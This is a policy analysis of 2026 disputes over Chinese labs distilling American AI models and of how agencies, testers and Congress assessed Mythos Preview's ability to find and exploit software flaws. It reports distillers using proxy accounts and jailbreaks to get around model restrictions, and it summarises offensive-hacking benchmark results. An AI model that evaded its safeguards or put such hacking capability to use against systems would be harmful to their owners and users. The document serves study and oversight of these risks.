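Anthropic caught MiniMax while the company was still collecting outputs. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This is consistent with distillation, since a distiller wants outputs from the best available model, but ordinary customers also switch to new models quickly. Anthropic's stronger evidence is that hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of one prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

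Proxy services, which resell access to American models, made it harder to identify who was sending requests. One of them ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers. Many customers bought access this way. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* describes a House report that found Claude access for sale on the Chinese shopping site Taobao, where the top listings showed 50,000 transactions. Separating a laboratory's requests from other customers' therefore depended on account data that Anthropic held. The company said that industry partners had corroborated some of its attributions, and that it was publishing "to make the evidence available". It published its findings and an approximation of one prompt, but no logs that anyone else could examine.

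Google has reported similar attempts on its models, which makes it less likely that Anthropic's charges are entirely unfounded. But all three accusers compete with the companies they accuse. The accounts in Defense One and Just Security include no reply from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax.

American companies also distil each other's models. Sokhansanj cites Elon Musk's testimony that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to at least some extent, and that AI companies generally do this to one another. Anthropic also called distillation a widely used and legitimate method. It objected to the false accounts, the evasion of its ban on Chinese customers, and competitors acquiring its models' abilities cheaply.

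Sokhansanj thought this distinction should guide the law. Trade secret law is a poor fit because distillers receive the kind of answers any customer can get. Using false identities to regain access after a company has cut it off might violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

### How much distillation explains

Anthropic used its findings to argue more broadly that the Chinese laboratories' rapid advances depended "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models, and that people were therefore wrong to see those advances as proof that export controls on chips had failed. It added that distillation at scale also requires advanced chips, and that the controls therefore limit distillation too.

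The point about chips is sound, but the argument as a whole is very hard to refute, because slow Chinese progress can be taken as evidence that the controls are working and fast progress as evidence that distillation is undermining them. Anthropic supports the controls and had an obvious interest in this reading.

Nobody outside the companies had quantified distillation's contribution. A Just Security author who favours sanctions on the Chinese laboratories conceded in the spring that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any of them. Sokhansanj pointed out that DeepSeek, which makes some of China's most powerful models, had by far the fewest exchanges on Anthropic's list, perhaps no more than an ordinary AI company would have. This is a fair challenge to Anthropic's conclusion, though the list covers only what Anthropic detected on its own service, and OpenAI had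 separately accused DeepSeek.

Even if the 16 million exchanges averaged 10,000 tokens each, a generous estimate, they would total 160 billion tokens, or about 1 per cent of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to train V3. The exchanges therefore could not have supplied a large model's general knowledge. But well-chosen examples have a much larger effect late in training, when a developer is teaching a model to reason or use tools. DeepSeek greatly improved its small models with about 800,000 examples, and MiniMax allegedly collected more than 13 million exchanges. Distillation on this scale could plausibly have helped a lot with coding and tool use, provided that the laboratory already had a strong model.

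Just Security put the Chinese capability lag at about seven months on average since 2023. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a memo from a policy institute that wants stronger action, cited a British government assessment of about eight months for the leading Chinese open-weight models and said that distillation had probably helped them. These estimates can't separate the effect of distillation from that of good engineers or smuggled chips.

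Sokhansanj wanted CAISI to study the question directly, including whether distillation improves dangerous capabilities and whether existing open-weight models already offer the same help. Another test would be whether Chinese progress slowed after American companies shut down the proxy accounts. By September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI were more certain. They named six Chinese companies and called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

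### The White House memorandum, NSTM-4

The White House formally took up the companies' accusation on 23 April 2026, when Michael Kratsios sent federal departments and agencies a memorandum titled "Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models", or NSTM-4. The memorandum said the government had information that foreign entities, based principally in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". It said the campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection, along with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions.

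The memorandum conceded that distillation does not reproduce a whole model. It warned that security measures could be lost and that distillers could undo the mechanisms that keep models "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". Kratsios also defended legitimate distillation, calling it a "vital part" of producing open models.

Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) lists four commitments. The government would:

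- tell American AI companies what it knew about the distillers and their tactics;
- help the companies coordinate their defences;
- work with them on best practices for detecting distillation, limiting it and dealing with the consequences;
- explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable.

The last of these was the vaguest. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, had suggested a day earlier that the administration might consider export controls, diplomatic protests and restrictions on particular technologies. The memorandum included none of these measures and imposed no penalties. An article in Just Security argued that this had an advantage, because the president can bargain with a penalty he can still withhold. That works only if the Chinese laboratories expect him to impose it, and the article acknowledged a long history of disappointing American responses to Chinese theft of intellectual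 property.

IAPS criticised the memorandum for not naming the legal powers that agencies would use or saying how they would enforce them. It also found nothing in the memorandum about chip exports, or about distillers who rent American chips in third countries. The memorandum did not name the companies responsible. It condemned one kind of distillation and praised another, so agencies would need to know how to tell them apart, but Digital Policy Alert's summary includes no number of accounts or exchanges at which distillation becomes "industrial-scale".

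Antitrust law complicated even the promise to help companies coordinate. According to an article in Just Security, the members of the Frontier Model Forum were sharing little information about distillation because they did not know how much the law allowed them to share. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had reassured companies that antitrust law need not prevent them from sharing information about cyber threats. The article recommended that the agencies do the same for distillation and that Congress follow with a statutory exemption. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved its sanctions bill 43 to 0 the day before the memorandum came out.

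On 24 April the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. Asia Times reported that the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the White House's claims groundless and an attack on China's progress in AI. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai treated the memorandum as an escalation of American technology controls "in the name of distillation". President Trump was due in Beijing three weeks later to discuss subjects including export controls and the theft of intellectual property.

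## How agencies and legislators judged Mythos Preview, April to June 2026

Distillation worried security officials more because the models in question were good at hacking. On 7 April 2026, about two weeks before the White House memorandum, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and claimed that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. British government testers, academics and members of Congress assessed the model over the next two months. The testers and academics published their methods and scores, while members of Congress drew on a company demonstration and a general's private remark, which a senator repeated in public.

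### From puzzles to real software

The simplest tests of hacking ability are capture-the-flag challenges. An evaluator hides a short string of text, the flag, in a system with a deliberate weakness, and the model has to exploit the weakness to read it. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model solved expert-level challenges 73 per cent of the time. No model had solved any at that level before April 2025. But each challenge tests one skill in isolation, and the format reveals that there is a flaw to find. A real intruder also has to move between machines undetected.

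Exploit-building benchmarks start from a known flaw and measure what the model can do with it. Many flaws only let an attacker crash a program. It is much harder to take over the program by making it run code of the attacker's choice.

ExploitBench, by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and many other programs. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch for the flaw, and has 300 turns to build an exploit. Software checks the result for 16 abilities, the highest of which is running arbitrary code. It replays the exploit with the memory laid out differently each time, so a model can't pass by hard-coding an address. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview ran arbitrary code on 21 of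 the 41 flaws. Only one other model did so, on two flaws and with the help of proprietary software. Cheng and his colleagues work for Anthropic, which ran the Claude models itself, but Lee and Brumley verified the results from the transcripts.

ExploitGym is larger, with 898 patched flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other open-source projects. In the main test, a model had two hours for each flaw, with some standard defences switched off. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157, compared with 15 for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. It captured another 69 flags by exploiting a different flaw from the intended one. These count as failures under the rules, although an attacker would consider them successes.

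Both benchmarks give the model a flaw to exploit, so they don't test whether it can find one. Since the flaws are public, a model might also remember a published exploit. A remembered exploit doesn't seem to explain at least one V8 result, because Lee wrote that Mythos had used an approach he had discussed privately and dismissed as too complex, and that no public information about it existed.

Anthropic also ran SCONE-bench, which scores models by how much money they could steal in a simulation from smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency). Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts in the test and took $35 million, about 75 per cent more than the second-best model. The total depends heavily on how much each contract held, so exploiting one more can add millions.

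A cyber range tests whether a model can combine these skills. UK AISI's main range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. The testers give the model access to the network and tell it to attack. Nobody defends the network, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. This is a serious omission, because Woodward and Rogoyski report that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had found in March that attacks by then-current models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, and said it could not be sure about well-defended ones.

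The last method is to have the model search real software for unknown flaws. It can't have memorised the answers, and the software's maker can fix any flaws the model finds. But nobody knows how many flaws the model missed, and people have to check what it reports. The method also doesn't test the model against defenders, because the model works on a copy of the program in a sealed environment.

### Anthropic's claims and who checked them

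Anthropic tested Mythos Preview mainly on real software because the model scored close to the maximum on older benchmarks. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described putting a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and asking the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. Many copies of the model worked at once on different files, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. Each copy read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check. Another copy then reviewed the findings and discarded trivial ones.

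The thousands of zero-days Anthropic announced came from searches like this. The oldest that Carlini and colleagues described was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. With no human help after the first request, the model also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related system, and wrote an exploit that gave anyone on the internet complete control of a server. Engineers without security training had asked for exploits in the evening and found working ones the next morning.

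Opus 4.6, an earlier model, had found a set of flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the new model produced 181 working exploits. Mythos Preview also picked 40 patched Linux flaws from a list of 100 and wrote working exploits for more than half of them, which supports the worry that attackers can use AI to work backwards from patches to exploits.

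Anthropic also reported failures. Mythos Preview found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them, because Linux has several layers of defence. Its successful Linux exploits worked only if the attacker already had an account on the machine. It also failed to build a working exploit for a flaw in the software that cloud companies use to keep their customers' programs apart.

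Anthropic said that one reason more than 99 per cent of the flaws were unpatched was the time it took to check reports. It paid security contractors to check the most serious ones before it sent them to the software's maintainers. Many maintainers could not have patched a flaw by 7 April because nobody had told them about it. If the flaws were real, an adversary with the same ability could have found nearly all of them still open.

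Anthropic's evidence on that point came from a sample of 198 reports. Its contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of them, and to within one level in 98 per cent. Carlini and colleagues extrapolated from this to over a thousand critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones, "if these results hold". The caveat was needed because the contractors saw the most serious reports first, and the rest may be less reliable. The risk of false alarms is lower for memory errors, which made up most of the examples, because standard tools can confirm them automatically.

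For many of the flaws it could not describe, Anthropic published a hash, which is a digital fingerprint of the written report. Once Anthropic releases a report, anyone can use the hash to confirm that the document existed in April, but until then the hash is not evidence that the flaw is real.

Outsiders confirmed part of the account. FFmpeg, a widely used video program, had already fixed three of the flaws by the announcement, and the FreeBSD flaw had a public identification number. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* adds that Mozilla patched 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, and that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high-severity or critical. A maintainer who issues a patch has good reason to think the flaw is real, so the Mozilla figure is strong evidence that the model finds many real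 flaws, though it doesn't show how many an attacker could have used. No outsider had checked the full count of thousands of flaws, or the exploits for every major browser, whose details Anthropic was withholding until the browser makers had issued patches.

### Three successes in ten

UK AISI tested Mythos Preview without relying on Anthropic's staff. In April the model became the first to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, so the score may understate what an attacker with a larger budget could do.

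Three in ten looks like a success rate of 30 per cent, but ten attempts are too few to pin the rate down. Suppose the model has the same chance p of finishing on every attempt, and no attempt affects another. The probability of exactly k successes in ten is then

P(k) = C(10, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(10 − k)

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of ten. To get an exact 95 per cent confidence interval, one looks for the lowest and highest values of p that would not make three successes too surprising. If p were 6.7 per cent, the model would succeed three or more times in only 2.5 per cent of such tests. If p were 65.2 per cent, it would succeed three times or fewer in only 2.5 per cent of them. The interval therefore runs from about 7 to 65 per cent.

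The test showed that the model could finish the range but not how reliably. For an attacker who can keep trying, finishing once may be enough. The chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^5, which is 83 per cent if p is 30 per cent and 29 per cent even if p is at the bottom of the interval. But an attacker can retry this easily only if nobody is defending the network. In a real company, a failed attempt might alert the security team, who could shut the intruder out before a second.

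The interval also covers only chance variation on one simulated network, The Last Ones. A thousand more attempts on it would make the interval much narrower but would not show how the model would do on a different network.

UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos's success rate was double that of the version tested a month earlier, but chance could explain the difference. The confidence interval for six successes runs from 26 to 88 per cent and overlaps heavily with the earlier version's. If both versions had a true success rate of 45 per cent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about a quarter of the time.

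A second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on the computers that run industrial equipment, provides better evidence of improvement. The April version got stuck in the office-network part, but the newer version finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so. GPT-5.5's score on The Last Ones matters because it shows that within weeks of the announcement a second American company had a model that could take over the same network. The equal scores of 3 out of 10 don't show that the two models were equally good, since each has the same wide interval.

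### How fast the ability grows

UK AISI also estimated how fast models were improving. It assigned each of a set of short, self-contained tasks the time a human expert would need, then calculated the length of task each model could complete 80 per cent of the time. This "time horizon" was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months since late 2024.

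A horizon that doubles every eight months grows by a factor of 2.8 in a year, and one that doubles every 4.7 months grows by a factor of 5.9. Just Security put the average lag for Chinese models in general at seven months. If hacking ability doubled every 4.7 months, a rival's model with that lag could manage tasks a little over a third as long as the leading model could.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded the faster trend. AISI said it could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a new trend, and its test set was running short of tasks hard enough to measure them. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, the longest took twelve, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. It did so within a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI keeps that limit low because the models would otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon.

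The human times are also rough, because experts were timed on just over a third of the tasks and UK AISI used estimates for the rest. But the trend before Mythos did not depend on any one model, since leaving out each in turn gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. UK AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from software tasks set by METR, a research non-profit. It seems safe to say that the horizon was doubling in months rather than years on puzzles with known solutions. UK AISI did not claim to know how this translates to defended systems.

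### The demonstration and the June hearing

In the week of the May letter, Anthropic executives demonstrated Mythos live to members of the House Homeland Security Committee. Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* cites two unnamed people, a committee aide and someone else familiar with the session. The aide said members saw how the model could identify and reason through software vulnerabilities, and that this "reinforced the urgency" of giving federal agencies the best American models. Neither person described the software under attack, the number of attempts or whether the model wrote an exploit.

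A live demonstration can make a technical danger much easier to grasp, and members used the session to ask about chips, safeguards and the protection of water systems. But a demonstration is a poor way to measure that danger, because the company that made the model ran the session and one successful run doesn't show how often the model fails. CISA, the most natural agency to give the committee a second opinion, reportedly lacked full access to Mythos.

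On 4 June the committee's cybersecurity subcommittee held a hearing on AI. The witnesses were Sandra Joyce of Google's threat intelligence group, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, Jack Cable of the start-up Corridor, and Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group. None of them represented Anthropic or an agency that had tested Mythos.

*House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) transcribes the opening statement of Andy Ogles, who chaired the hearing. He said that skilled researchers had until recently needed months to find a serious unknown flaw in common software, and that models could now find and exploit such flaws without help, "at machine speed", in the systems behind almost the whole economy. He asked his colleagues to imagine a Chinese state hacker, like those already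 inside American power and water networks, using such a model.

The first part of Ogles's statement fits Anthropic's account, in which professional testers said some of the model's exploits would have taken them weeks. The second part goes beyond what the published tests showed. Mythos Preview had failed to exploit the Linux kernel remotely, and Linux runs a large share of the world's servers. UK AISI had no result for a network with defenders. Ogles may have learned more in private briefings, but his statement cited no test.

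### "Almost all of our classified systems"

On 11 June, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate Banking Committee hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He named General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command, as his source. Warner had said in May that Rudd had briefed him and the Intelligence Committee's Republican chairman on the model.

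Warner was arguing that the government should require tests of advanced models before release. The hearing, titled "AI and the American Dream", was about AI and the economy. Senator Angela Alsobrooks's office (2026) listed the witnesses as an industry lobbyist, fellows of two conservative think tanks and a director of the research institute AI Now. Nobody on the panel could have confirmed or corrected what Rudd had told Warner.

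*The Economist* quoted the remark accurately, but according to Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*, social media users then took it out of context. By 21 June people were sharing it as the NSA's own confirmation that an AI had breached the agency. Shashank Joshi, the magazine's defence editor, said that the quotation had lost its context. The NSA had made no public statement.

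The fullest account of the test came from an unnamed American official who spoke to the Associated Press on 23 June. KIRO 7 carried the story as *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run the authorised test together under Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use Mythos for defence. The official said that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

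This contradicts Warner on the most important point, because a model can find a flaw in a system without breaking into it. Each account also suited the man who gave it, since Warner wanted compulsory testing and an official has reason to play down weaknesses in the government's most sensitive systems. Neither man published a document that would settle the disagreement.

Some basic facts about the test also remained secret:

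- which systems the agencies tested, and therefore what "almost all" was a share of;
- what the model started with, such as source code, passwords or a connection inside the network;
- whether security staff were watching for an attack and could respond;
- how much human testers helped;
- what counted as breaking in.

Agencies normally keep classified networks separate from the internet, so the testers presumably gave the model access that a foreign hacker would first have to obtain. Such a test can reveal serious weaknesses that an insider or a well-placed spy could use, but it would not show that someone in Beijing with the same model could get in from outside.

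Security specialists took the story calmly. IANS Research's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) treated it as a sign of how quickly AI can find bugs in old and custom-built systems that are hard to modernise. On this reading, the result reflects the age of the government's systems as much as the skill of the model. IANS's advisers recommended dividing networks into isolated parts and improving detection while planning longer-term upgrades. The NSA reportedly used Mythos on its own systems and on Microsoft's software. According to eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*, the officials behind that account did not say which bugs the model had found or whether the agency already knew about them.

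More than 100 security experts and executives signed a letter asking the administration to lift its June restrictions on Anthropic's models. They called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into exploits but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Many said they regularly used other models for security work, so they had relevant experience, but they also wanted their access back. Published tests partly support their view. GPT-5.5 had matched the April version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, but in May no other model came close to Mythos Preview at building browser exploits on ExploitBench.

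### The measures in the May letter

In a May letter, 35 House members asked for better evidence than Congress was getting. The Office of Rep. Latta letter called for a process, involving CAISI, CISA, the NSA and other agencies, to recognise sudden jumps in what models can do. For hacking, the members wanted agencies to determine how reliably a model finds or exploits particular kinds of flaw, how many tokens it uses to produce something useful, and how well its guardrails prevent misuse. The results would help officials judge whether releasing a model, or giving more people access to it, would help defenders or attackers more.

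| Measure in the letter | Public evidence by the end of June 2026 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Types of flaw a model can reliably find or exploit | Exploit-building scores; UK AISI's time horizons and ranges; patches by Mozilla and others | Results against active defenders; the number of flaws missed |
| Token cost per useful flaw, exploit or patch | Anthropic's costs for a few searches; UK AISI's token limits | The cost of failed searches and human checking; any figure for patches |
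| Effectiveness of guardrails | Almost nothing for Mythos Preview | How often a determined user gets past them, and at what cost |

The cost of an attack determines how many adversaries could afford one and how often. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues pointed out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The thousand runs together cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings, which works out to a few hundred dollars per finding. Most of those findings would be of little use to an attacker, and the total excludes the cost of having people check them.

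The cost per success on the cyber range is likewise the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. IBTimes UK gives Anthropic's price for Mythos as $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, so an attempt that used all 100 million tokens would cost between $2,500 and $12,500. At a success rate of 30 per cent, a complete takeover of the simulated network costs roughly $8,000 to $42,000. Across the full confidence interval for the April test, it could cost anywhere from about $4,000 to nearly $190,000. Even the top figure is small for a government, but the estimate is too imprecise for officials to tell which criminal groups could afford it.

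Testers paid the least attention to safeguards. UK AISI gave no figure for how often safeguards had stopped Mythos Preview. Evaluators often switch safeguards off to measure the most a model can do, as British and American officials did with American models in July when comparing them with a Chinese one. This is the right way to estimate what a thief would gain from the weights, since a thief can remove the safeguards. But to decide whether to let more customers use a model, officials need to test it with the safeguards on and skilled people trying to get round them.

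The members asked for a briefing within 30 days and a written answer within 45. They also wanted a secure way for companies and agencies to share classified evaluations, and prompt briefings for Congress when a new capability affected national security. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that addressed some of these requests. It directed the secretaries of the Treasury, Homeland Security and War to develop a classified process for benchmarking AI hacking abilities and a voluntary system for the government to examine models before release.

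## The argument that adversaries will soon catch up, May to July 2026

The 35 House members wanted these measurements because they did not expect the American lead in AI hacking to last. In their letter of 13 May, which the Office of Rep. Latta published, they urged the government to make sure that the lead "hardens American infrastructure before our adversaries use these tools against us". The argument has four premises:

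1. Models like Mythos find serious flaws faster than people can patch them.
2. An adversary such as China will get a comparable model.
3. With that model, the adversary will find many of the same flaws.
4. It will get the model before organisations, at their present pace, have fixed those flaws.

If all four are true, American defenders should use the lead to find and fix the flaws first. Bob Latta, a Republican, led the letter with Doris Matsui, a Democrat. He said in a statement quoted by MeriTalk that America's adversaries "are not waiting for us to figure this out".

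Good evidence supports the first premise. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high-severity or critical flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Patches also don't protect users until they install them. In a letter that the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published in November, senators wrote that testing and installing patches across connected systems can take weeks or months.

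Some evidence supports the third premise too. VulnCheck, a security company, reviewed the findings Anthropic had made public and counted 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Other people were evidently finding the same flaws, though we can't tell from the count how many of them a rival's model would find.

The second and fourth premises are weaker. The members wrote that adversaries would almost certainly try to get a comparable system, which is a claim about intentions, and they did not estimate when anyone would succeed.

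### How long the lead might last

Two House Democrats, George Whitesides and Chrissy Houlahan, had already asked the Defense Department for an estimate in April, without offering one of their own. According to *Reps. Whitesides, Houlahan Demand Pentagon Explain Cybersecurity Capability Gap*, from Whitesides' office, they put five questions to Pete Hegseth, the head of the department. One was how long the department thought adversaries would need to develop comparable AI hacking tools, and what it planned to do when they had them. Three others were about fixing the flaws that Mythos had found in systems the military depends on, whether the department's purchasing and compliance rules were helping adversaries, and whether Anthropic's contacts with government agencies had included the department. The last was whether the department had assessed the harm to security from Hegseth's decision to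 designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which the two members said was keeping the military from using Mythos on its own systems.

Others' estimates over the next few months didn't all measure the same thing. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it expected many other AI companies, which would include American ones, to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. It did not explain how it had arrived at the range. In July Michael McCaul, a Republican on the House Homeland Security Committee, said that China was "three to five months behind us", but in the committee's press release the same week he said it was "no longer months behind us". He gave no source for either statement, and they can't both be literally true. Just Security's average of about seven months was for Chinese models in general. A rival could be further behind or closer in hacking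 specifically, and British and American testers measured that gap for one Chinese model in July.

How much of the lead remains also depends on when it began. If a five-month lead began when Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April, more than half of it would be gone by 27 June, the members' deadline for a written answer from Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

### What the members asked for

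The letter asked Cairncross to bring agencies and companies together, with CISA leading the work on vulnerabilities. It made seven requests:

1. Plan for a flood of reports about flaws, including how to verify them, remove duplicates and decide which to fix first.
2. Work out which pieces of software the most important systems depend on, without publishing a "target map for adversaries".
3. Find and fix flaws before adversaries do, by getting cheap or free access to models for open-source maintainers and helping operators of critical infrastructure install patches.
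4. Decide which findings to publish, which to share only with vetted defenders and which to keep inside the government.
5. Set up a voluntary system through which AI companies give vetted defenders early access to new models.
6. Watch for sudden jumps in what models can do, and plan for emergencies.
7. Tell Congress which laws stand in the way, and whether the government has the power to patch systems without their owners' consent when an attack is imminent.

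In their fourth request, the members asked whether AI-discovered flaws would require changes to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which US agencies use to decide whether to report a software flaw to its maker or keep it secret for spying. A short American lead strengthens the case for reporting, because a rival with a similar model is more likely to find a flaw that an American agency is keeping secret. But American intelligence and military hackers can also use models like Mythos, so some parts of the government have a reason to leave flaws unfixed.

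For the sixth request, the members listed five emergencies: the theft of a model's weights, unauthorised access to a restricted model, successful distillation of Mythos-class abilities, a foreign or open-weight model that is as good at hacking, and a comparable American model with weak or no safeguards. The last could happen without a foreign adversary, since an American company could end the lead by releasing a model carelessly.

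Cairncross's office does not appear to have published a reply. Axios reported that when the letter came out, the White House was already considering an executive order on the subject but had delayed it, partly because officials disagreed about how aggressive new rules should be. President Trump signed the order on 2 June, and it covered testing and early government access. Andy Ogles told Hendrix's readers and his own subcommittee that it left open how CISA would turn that access into practical help for infrastructure operators.

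Cairncross said in a recorded interview on 29 September that the administration wanted to deploy advanced AI quickly without a "top-down regulatory regime", MeriTalk's *Cairncross* reported. He also said that AI was mostly exposing security problems that people had left alone for decades, such as old systems and devices their makers no longer support.

### Who could use the models

Anthropic had designed Project Glasswing around much the same argument. From 7 April it let about 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software. By 22 May they had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws. On 14 April OpenAI set out its own trusted access programme, which limited access to vetted users. Two weeks later it published a plan that the House members summarised as an effort to "democratize cyber defense".

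The US government had made Mythos harder for its own agencies to use. In February President Trump had told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use it unconditionally and Hegseth issued his designation. By mid-April, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), officials were negotiating to use Mythos anyway. Axios also reported that later that month they were drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the designation.

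Access was uneven in the meantime. The NSA was using Mythos even though its parent department had declared Anthropic a risk, and CAISI was reportedly testing the model. But CISA, the agency that the House members wanted to lead the response, did not have it as of 21 April, according to two unnamed people cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). CISA had lost more than a third of its staff, though Axios could not tell whether that explained the delay. It got full access in June, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026), but Cairncross's office had not yet set clear rules for using the model.

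At the end of April the White House objected when Anthropic proposed giving Mythos to about 70 more organisations. An official confirmed the objection to Bloomberg (Lowenkron and Anderson, *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*). The Wall Street Journal's sources gave two reasons, which The Star repeated in *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The first was security, and the second was that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve around 120 organisations without slowing the government's own use. More chips would address only the second concern.

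Five weeks later Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, roughly twice as many as the White House had opposed. They included power, water and healthcare organisations. Anthropic said it had worked closely with the government for several weeks but did not say whether the White House still objected. The export licence requirement for Anthropic's newer models followed ten days after the announcement.

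The White House did have one real incident to worry about. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few members of a private online forum gained access to Mythos the day Anthropic announced it and used it regularly for the next two weeks. They had not used it for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The Next Web added that someone working for an Anthropic contractor appeared to have been involved. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access extended beyond that contractor's systems.

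This is a reason to be careful about adding users, since each new organisation brings its own contractors and employees. But the group got in when Mythos had only about 50 official users, so keeping the number small had not been enough. Anthropic was lucky, because a state intelligence service could have got in the same way.

### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how access and the length of the lead affect each other. The monthly rates in it are illustrative. Suppose that defenders fix a share r of the remaining flaws each month. After n months, they have closed

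1 − (1 − r)^n

of the flaws that were open at the start. At 20 per cent a month, a five-month lead closes 1 − 0.8^5, or 67 per cent, and a twelve-month lead closes 93 per cent.

| Share of remaining flaws fixed each month | 5-month lead | 8-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 67 per cent closed | 83 per cent closed | 93 per cent closed |
| 10 per cent | 41 per cent closed | 57 per cent closed | 72 per cent closed |

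Now suppose the government restricts access to a model to keep it from adversaries. The restriction lengthens the lead from five months to eight, but fewer defenders can use the model, so they fix flaws at half the rate. They close 57 per cent of the flaws instead of 67, which leaves the country worse protected despite the longer lead. To break even at the lower rate, the lead would have to last about 10.6 months, slightly more than twice as long as before.

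On the same numbers, widening access helps defenders, up to a point. If more users double the fixing rate from 10 to 20 per cent a month, defenders fix more flaws before adversaries catch up, even if the lead shrinks from eight months to just above 3.8. Wider access could also lead to the weights leaking after one month, when defenders would have fixed only 20 per cent of the flaws. If the lead is otherwise eight months, widening access is still better on average as long as the chance of that leak is below about 42 per cent. That margin is generous, but the calculation treats all flaws as equally dangerous, and an attacker may need only one.

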